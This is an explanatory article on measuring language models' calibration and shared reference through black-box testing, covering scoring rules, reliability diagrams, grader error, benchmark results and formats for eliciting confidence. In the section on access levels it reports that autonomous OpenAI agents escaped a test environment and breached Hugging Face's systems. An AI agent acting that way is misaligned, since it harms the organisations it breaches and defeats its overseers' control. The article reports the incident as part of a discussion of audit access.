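# Measuring calibration and shared reference in AI systems without access to internal states

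## What can be observed from outside an AI system

Black-box testing is the study of a system through its inputs and outputs alone. Testers can use it to measure an AI system's calibration, which is how closely the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. They can also measure shared reference, which holds when the system's words refer to the same things as the tester's. Most of the evidence on both is about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text.

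Suppose a tester asks a commercial chatbot when the musician John Williams was born, and it answers 1932 with 90% confidence. That is correct for the composer of the *Star Wars* scores, but a well-known classical guitarist of the same name was born in 1941. If the tester meant the guitarist, marking the answer wrong would count against the system's stated confidence, even though the error came from the ambiguous name. The tester therefore has to establish which John Williams the system meant before scoring its confidence. Even then, a single reply cannot show whether the system is well calibrated, because a well-calibrated system still gets one in ten answers wrong when it states 90% confidence.

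### Levels of access

What a tester can do depends on how much access the developer gives. With text-only access, the tester sends a question and reads the reply. At the next level, the tester also receives token probabilities, which the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. Deeper access includes the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A tester with access to the activations can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as whether an answer is correct.

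The names for these levels vary between authors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places token probabilities under "grey-box" access and reserves "white-box" for full access to activations and the signals used in training. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not the model's weights. The meaning of "black-box" varies a little less. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses it for methods that work from visible outputs, without token probabilities or internal states. That strict sense fits the tester with the chatbot.

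Outside observers usually cannot see a model's token probabilities. Chat windows don't show them, and programmers who use an application programming interface (API) often can't get them either. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page describes an option that returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but warns that support for its options differs by model. In documentation from the period of OpenAI's o3 model, Microsoft listed the option as unsupported for reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before an answer. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported an error message to the same effect, though one of them did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* stated that the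 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports usable log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

Professional evaluators get somewhat better access, but it varies. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning text added, and often for days rather than weeks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide what access outsiders get. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how limited that access can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only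 external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, but they had less access than any chatbot user because they could not query the main model involved.

Developers restrict outside access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture even from its log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks.

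How much a tester loses by having only text depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could read. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger network mattered more than access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as its real one. For detecting lies by four large language models, the important gain came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the training data. None of these tasks measures calibration or reference, so we can only guess how far the results carry over. Lie detection is perhaps the most similar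 task, since it also looks for something the reply does not directly show.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. The network turns the question into arrays of numbers, passes them through a series of processing blocks and produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A last step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The program then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds that word to the question and runs the whole sequence through the network again, and this time it may pick "Fincher". This random selection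 is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers each time it is asked.

A setting called temperature controls how even the lottery is. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the softmax function with every logit divided by $T$. Take an invented vocabulary of three first names with logits 2, 1 and 0:

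| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Quentin | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Sofia | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. The network's scores are the same in all three columns, but a tester who asked 100 times would expect to see "David" about 87 times at the lowest of these temperatures and about 51 times at the highest. The spread of answers therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and the tester may be unable to change the temperature. OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 on models that support the option. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature.

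Token probabilities, where a provider supplies them, measure how likely a particular wording is, not how confident the model is in the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, and this product shrinks quickly with length. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. A long answer can therefore have a tiny probability and still be almost certainly true, because the same answer can be worded in many other ways. In reasoning models, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning already generated. Once that reasoning has arrived at 1932, the token "1932" may be nearly certain to follow, no matter how likely another run was to arrive at 1941.

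For short answers, a tester can estimate probabilities that a closed interface does not report by repeating the same question. If the answer "David" has a probability of 66.5%, then 100 independent trials estimate it with a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. A more open interface would return the probability in a single query.

### Confidence, calibration and reference

Confidence expresses how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Wang and Zhang, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use "uncertainty" to describe how widely the possible answers to a question spread. The two usually move in opposite directions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model can be uncertain over its whole range of outputs and still express high confidence in one of them. The chatbot's "90% confident" is a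 stated confidence, a number reported in text. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Whether language models have credences at all is disputed, and the word "confident" in a reply does not settle the dispute.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If a well-calibrated system assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 answers, about 180 of them should be correct. The John Williams reply can be included in such a count once the tester decides what would make it correct.

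The referent of a word or phrase is the thing it picks out. A tester and a chatbot have shared reference for "John Williams" if both use the name for the same man. Agreement between their statements is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Both could accept that John Williams is a famous musician who has performed with major orchestras, even if one meant the composer and the other meant the guitarist. Disagreement is also unreliable evidence that they mean different men, because a system could mean the same composer as the tester and wrongly give his birth year as 1930. Philosophers of language have long debated what makes a name refer to one thing rather than another, and the answer affects how much any test of how a system uses a name can prove.

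### Kinds of behavioural evidence

The most direct evidence is what the system reports about itself. The tester can ask for its confidence as a percentage, or infer it from phrases like "I am fairly sure". This takes very little effort, but Wang and Zhang warn that the report may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the request.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives evidence of its confidence that does not rely on self-description. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials would get a confidence of around 95%. One that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times would get around 40%. Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a tester asks when John Williams was born, meaning the guitarist, a chatbot that always takes the name to mean the composer will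 give the wrong year, 1932, every time.

Suppose the tester now objects that the year was 1941. If the chatbot changes its answer without being given any evidence, its 90% did not indicate much resistance to pressure. If it changes its answer only after the tester supplies a page from the guitarist's biography, the change looks more like a response to evidence. The chatbot might also reply that 1941 is the guitarist's year, which would tell the tester more about how it uses the name than about what it means by 90%.

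A tester can compare a system's stated confidence with its choices. For example, the tester can give one point for a correct answer, deduct four for a wrong one and give none for declining. With confidence $p$, answering has an expected value of $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. If a system states 90% confidence and then declines, its choice is inconsistent with its stated confidence, at least if it acts to gain points.

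The most useful evidence about shared reference comes from watching how the system uses words with a partner. The tester might supply short descriptions of six musicians, without their names, and ask which of them is John Williams. The two can then keep referring to the same people over several rounds, often in shorter phrases, while the tester checks whether the system still picks the intended person each time. A wrong pick can reveal a mismatch that would have gone unnoticed in ordinary conversation.

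### Reliability and internal states

A tester may want to know whether the system's answers are reliable enough to act on. If answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time on a large and suitable set of questions, a user facing similar questions has good reason to use the number as a guide. Similarly, someone who needs the chatbot to use names without confusing the two musicians can test whether it does.

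Calibration does not establish what state inside the system produces its stated confidence. A system might learn from its training text that people sound about 90% sure of the birth years of famous musicians and about 60% sure of those of obscure ones. If it repeats those confidence levels and its own answers happen to be right at the same rates, it will be calibrated on such questions, though nothing in it need have assessed this answer about this John Williams. Keeling and Street discuss this possibility in connection with honesty, quoting an observation by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated individual. They observe that whether a credence lies behind the probabilities does not matter to someone who only wants usable ones. It does matter to researchers who want a system to report its own state truthfully.

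Whether a system estimates its own accuracy or imitates people's usual tone of certainty matters in practice, because a good test result covers only the kinds of question, the model version and the settings that the tester tried. An imitating system would be miscalibrated in any field where that tone is a poor guide to the system's own accuracy, and the tester could not have predicted this from the original result.

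## Scoring confidence against correct answers

To score a system's confidence, a tester needs the confidence in each answer, written as a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formulas are the same whether the confidence is a number the system states or the share of its repeated answers that agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply what a tester needs, yet developers seldom report calibration. They checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

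### Calibration and reliability diagrams

Let $q$ be the confidence a system gives to an answer and $Y$ the outcome. The system is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q] = q$$

for every confidence level it uses. The left-hand side is the accuracy of all the answers given confidence $q$, taken over a whole population of questions, so a system can be calibrated on one population and not on another. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, note that a forecaster can satisfy this definition just by repeating the overall average. If a chatbot gets 60% of a tester's music questions right and says "60%" after every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but the user has no idea which answers to check.

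To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. Over about three weeks, the model solved nine of the remaining 87, whereas its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

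| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with mean confidence $\bar{q}_b$ and accuracy $\bar{y}_b$, then

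$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{q}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

For the conjectures ECE is 0.513, which means that the stated probabilities missed the success rates by 51 percentage points on average.

### Proper scoring rules

The chatbot that always says "60%" would get a perfect ECE of 0, so ECE alone cannot identify useful confidence. The Brier score compares each answer's confidence $q_i$ with its own outcome $y_i$:

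$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and assigning 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25. The model scored 0.351 on the 87 conjectures, which is worse than assigning 50% every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. To see why, suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster reports $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

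$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot control $p(1-p)$. The other term, $(q-p)^2$, is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or understatement makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking rules reward misreporting confidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, without the square. A forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training a system on that rule would teach it to exaggerate.

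The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\right]$$

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under log loss. At 99% the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity. Since chatbots sometimes report 100% confidence, one wrong answer could make the average log loss infinite. A tester who uses log loss has to decide in advance how to treat such answers, perhaps by counting 100% as 99.9%, and this choice can noticeably change the result.

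With either score, part of the penalty is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster cannot predict every outcome. On real questions, nobody knows how large that part is. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by creating three simulated worlds in which they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome. One memo, for example, describes a healthcare company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. They gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the exact ones. This divergence is the model's expected log loss minus that of the true probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest when predicting whether journals would accept papers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on loan defaults and on whether an AI agent had hidden a secret in a file name. However,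 these tasks measure a model's confidence about events, not its confidence that its own answers are right.

### Ranking answers with AUROC

Sometimes the tester only needs to know which answers are more likely to be right. AUROC measures this kind of discrimination. If $q^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $q^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q^+ > q^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q^+ = q^-)$$

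AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a system halved every confidence it reported, its AUROC would stay the same, even if its calibration changed a lot.

For the conjectures, the AUROC is 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could have saved effort by starting with the conjectures the model ranked highest, even though its probabilities were far too high. However, with only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10 by a standard approximation, so the true value could be close to 0.5.

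A model can also be well calibrated but poor at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its correct ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports this from a comparison of 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice test.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate these two qualities. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $q_k$ and accuracy $\bar{y}_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Then

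$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(q_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is an error term here, despite its name, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the groups differ widely in accuracy, which lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

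Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Forecaster A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, 40 of them right, and 0.3 to the other 50, 20 of them right. B's confidence is 0.1 too high in the first group and 0.1 too low in the second, so the reliability term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The groups' accuracies, 0.8 and 0.4, are each 0.2 away from the overall 0.6, so the resolution is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

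| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.620 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.708 |

B is worse calibrated than A but more informative, and it has the better Brier score and log loss. B's miscalibration is also easier to correct than A's lack of information. If a user learns from past results to read B's 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.3 as 0.4, ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. Relabelling can't help A, which gives every answer the same number.

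*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a similar contrast in real data. It tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, and compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten repeated answers, after calibrating both. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models got only 28% of these questions right, and the calibrated stated confidence mostly stayed near that average, as forecaster A's did.

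The conjectures show the opposite problem. Applying Murphy's formula to the five bands gives a reliability term of about 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09. Together these terms only approximate the Brier score because the probabilities within each band vary. Nearly all the avoidable loss came from probabilities that were too high, and there was too little ranking information to offset it.

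### Errors in the measurement

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If all of forecaster B's answers go into a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so B's ECE drops from 0.10 to 0. Smaller changes in binning also matter. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations. With 10 bins, the probe and stated confidence had almost the same ECE (0.034 and 0.033), but with 15 bins the figures were 0.050 and 0.037. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

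Small samples push ECE upwards. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 90% confidence to ten answers will often get eight or ten right instead of nine, and the average gap between its accuracy and 90% is 7 percentage points. With 1,000 answers the average gap is less than 1 point. ECE counts gaps in both directions as error, so these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. Dai and colleagues could check this kind of bias directly because they knew the true probabilities. In two of their three worlds, a related measure of miscalibration within groups was above zero even when they scored the true probabilities.

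The number of questions can also overstate the amount of evidence. The highest band of conjectures contains only one problem, which the model failed to solve, so its 0% success rate is almost no evidence of how the model does when it states 90%. Some of the conjectures were also so closely related that one argument solved two of them and another solved three. Neither issue can explain the overall overconfidence, because the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the mean stated probability of 61.7%.

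Every score also assumes that the answers were marked correctly. When there are thousands of free-text answers, testers often have another model mark them. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a very hard exam with 2,500 questions, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each answer with the official one, and warns that a different judge might decide borderline cases differently. Marking errors do not always average out. If a grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time will be scored as right only 85.5% of the time, so it will look overconfident.

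Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 of their automatic marks and found five mistakes. All five were correct mathematical answers that a grading program had rejected because of their formatting. The human and automatic marks agreed on 97.5% of answers overall but only 90% of the answers this program had marked, so high overall agreement can hide a weak grader. A grader may also reject a correct answer because it takes a name to mean someone else, as could happen with the two John Williamses.

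A badly worded question can distort a score even when every answer is marked correctly. Khaitan and colleagues had a computer check every proof, but two of the model's solutions worked because the problem statements were missing conditions. In one, setting a variable to zero made an equation impose no real restriction. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both solutions because they were correct for the problems as written but did not settle the conjectures that mathematicians had in mind. Counting them would have raised the tally from nine to eleven.

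### How recent models score

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, appeared in July 2026 and has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A quarter are puzzles about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations, and another ask for particular words from well-known books. The rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and stated a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice was right. It answered the whole set three times, and the benchmark counted a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence. One human volunteer also took the test, with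 internet access and a minute per question.

The table gives results for the volunteer and six of the models. The last column shows the Brier score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. This score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
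| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, Gemini because it got more answers right and Claude because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence separated right and wrong answers best of all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than one fixed number for every answer. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, assuming 55% for every answer would be better than using its stated confidence.

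ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% expects a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. This comparison is a little unfair to them. The guesser scores well by being wrong most of the time and saying so. Claude Opus 4.1 falls just short of the guesser's score, but it got two-thirds of the questions right and its confidence was clearly informative.

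Small differences between models on this test mean little. The Brier scores of the two leaders had standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012 across runs, which do not include the effect of choosing a different 200 questions. On the "unknowable" questions, models usually gave 25% confidence, as the instructions suggested for a pure guess, but the stronger ones were right far more often. Some of the answers may have been easier to guess than intended, although the volunteer got only 28% of them right.

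Tests of newer models have been smaller or more specialised. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a question-answering test for AI agents. In the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 123 answers. Its mean confidence on these was 98.5%, but it got only 82.9% right. Fable 5 put 97 answers in the same range, with a mean confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. It was less well calibrated on the 20 answers it gave confidence in the 80s, getting 13 of them right.

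*AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, from The Decoder, describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 16 models on 200 cases. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, an equally confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Fable 5 led the models with 758 points out of 2,000, against 988.7 for a panel of radiologists. These scores reflect both diagnostic skill and calibration. If lower confidence shrinks the gain and the loss equally, the scoring rule is not proper, because anyone more than 50% sure would score best on average by claiming full confidence.

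On *Humanity's Last Exam*, most models are still badly overconfident. Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. The most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% of questions right, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The second most accurate gets 46.5% right, with an error of 20. When the exam first came out, models typically scored below 10%, with errors above 80. Part of the overconfidence arises because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This affects the models used for filtering most, and later models probably less.

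### Calibration on new questions

A model's calibration on one test may tell us little about its calibration on another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. We would expect this if a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy as questions get harder. A system that reports about 80% confidence whatever the difficulty will be calibrated on a test where it gets 80% right, overconfident where it gets 50% and underconfident where it gets 95%.

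OpenAI's recent models range from heavily underconfident to heavily overconfident. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that on a test of reasoning and web search, GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence on tasks where it succeeded about 75% of the time. Kirgis suspects that developers overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models. But GPT-5.6 Sol was about 16 points overconfident when answering questions as an agent, and its Ultra version was 51 points overconfident about open conjectures. Because the models and tasks both differ, these figures do not isolate the effect of the questions. They do show that a user cannot take a correction learned on one test, such as "add 50 points", and apply it to the next model or kind of problem.

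## Asking a system how confident it is

Calculating the Brier score or any other measure of calibration requires a confidence for every answer. A tester who can only read text has to get it from the system's replies, and the easiest way is to ask. The tester can ask in several formats, and the same system can express high confidence in an answer in one format and low confidence in another.

### Where the method came from

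Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to show a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on about 10,000 of its answers to addition and subtraction problems. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so if it got 30% of a type right, it learned to say 30% after every problem of that type. On new kinds of question, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.220, against 0.341 for a fixed confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, it only matched the fixed confidence (0.155 against 0.153).

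*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) measured confidence by showing a model its own answer and asking whether it was true. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the token "True". A tester without access to token probabilities can estimate this by asking many times and counting how often the model answers "True".

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could state their confidence as a number without special training. These numbers were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten repeated answers, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE). However, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models remained miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence, across a range of prompting methods.

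### Five formats

The table gives a sample request and an invented reply for each format. The question is always when the musician John Williams was born.

| Format | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number after reasoning | Think step by step, then give your answer and the probability that it is correct. | The best-known John Williams is the film composer, born in 1932. Answer: 1932. Confidence: 90%. |
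| Several candidates | Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is correct. | 1932: 85%. 1941: 25%. |
| Full distribution | List the possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. | 1932: 78%. 1941: 17%. None of the above: 5%. |
| Verbal hedge | Answer, then choose one: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing, no idea. | 1932. Fairly confident. |
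| Answer or pass | A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass scores 0. Answer or pass. | 1932. |

A single number is the easiest reply to score, but small changes in the request affect it. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's expected calibration error on trivia questions was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.131 when they asked for the confidence in a second message. Asking for reasoning first did not improve calibration. The number may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues.

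Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, attribute part of models' overconfidence to considering only one answer. Asking for several candidate answers is meant to prevent this. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-4 on science questions, its ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.140 with two and 0.056 with four. But after they rescaled the confidences to fit the data, its Brier score was slightly worse with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165). The extra guesses seem to have lowered inflated confidences without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

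The sample reply gives its two candidates probabilities that add up to 110%, although at most one can be the year the tester wants. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which such totals were common. The full distribution must add up to 100%, and "none of the above" lets the model assign probability to answers it did not list.

Asking for a distribution over possible answers did best in most of Wang, Ma and Liu's tests. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.263 with a single number, 0.178 with two candidates and 0.136 with a distribution. Its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and then 0.760, while its accuracy barely changed. On open-ended questions, removing "none of the above" raised the ECE of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.331 to 0.501. A distribution is less suitable when a model cannot easily list the plausible alternatives. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Qwen3-4B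 did worse with a distribution than with a single number on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

A distribution can also show what the doubt is about. The sample reply assigns 17% to 1941, the guitarist's birth year, which suggests that much of the doubt is about which John Williams the tester means. A single figure of 78% would not distinguish this from doubt about the composer's birth year.

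A verbal hedge such as "fairly confident" must be converted to a number before it can be scored. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in a survey, and the other used the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase. GPT-4's ECE on science questions was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the fitted ones, so its phrases carried usable information even though they didn't match people's interpretations. The fitted values must come from separate questions, because setting a phrase's value to the model's accuracy on the answers being scored would guarantee perfect calibration.

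If the system hedges in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list, the tester can have another model read the reply and assign a confidence score. Wang and Zhang give the example of turning "I am not very sure" into 0.3. The score then depends on the second model's judgement as well as on what the first one expressed.

### The answer-or-pass threshold

The last format asks for no statement of confidence at all. Suppose the system's answer has probability $p$ of being right. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 2 for a wrong one, answering has an expected score of

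$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-2) = 3p - 2$$

Passing scores 0, so answering pays only if $3p - 2 > 0$, that is, if $p > 2/3$. More generally, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and a pass earns $r$, answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda + r}{1 + \lambda}$$

One choice only shows whether the system's confidence is above or below the threshold. The tester can narrow this down by changing the penalty for a mistake. If the system answers when the penalty is 2 points and passes when it is 4, its confidence should lie between 67% and 80%.

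This reasoning assumes that the system responds to the stakes, and many models hardly do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer and a score of zero for passing. When the penalty is 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly everything, even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where they were usually wrong. On that exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini followed its stated confidence in only 26% of its decisions to answer or pass. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

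GPT-5 mini does respond to payoffs, however. *I-CALM* (2026) started from a game with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for a pass, so answering scores better on average than passing only when confidence is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold above 99%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong stayed about the same (41.8% before, 42.5% after). Raising the reward for a pass to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. A pass then earned more than even a right answer, yet the model still answered some questions. It seems to have responded to how attractive passing sounded without working out the threshold.

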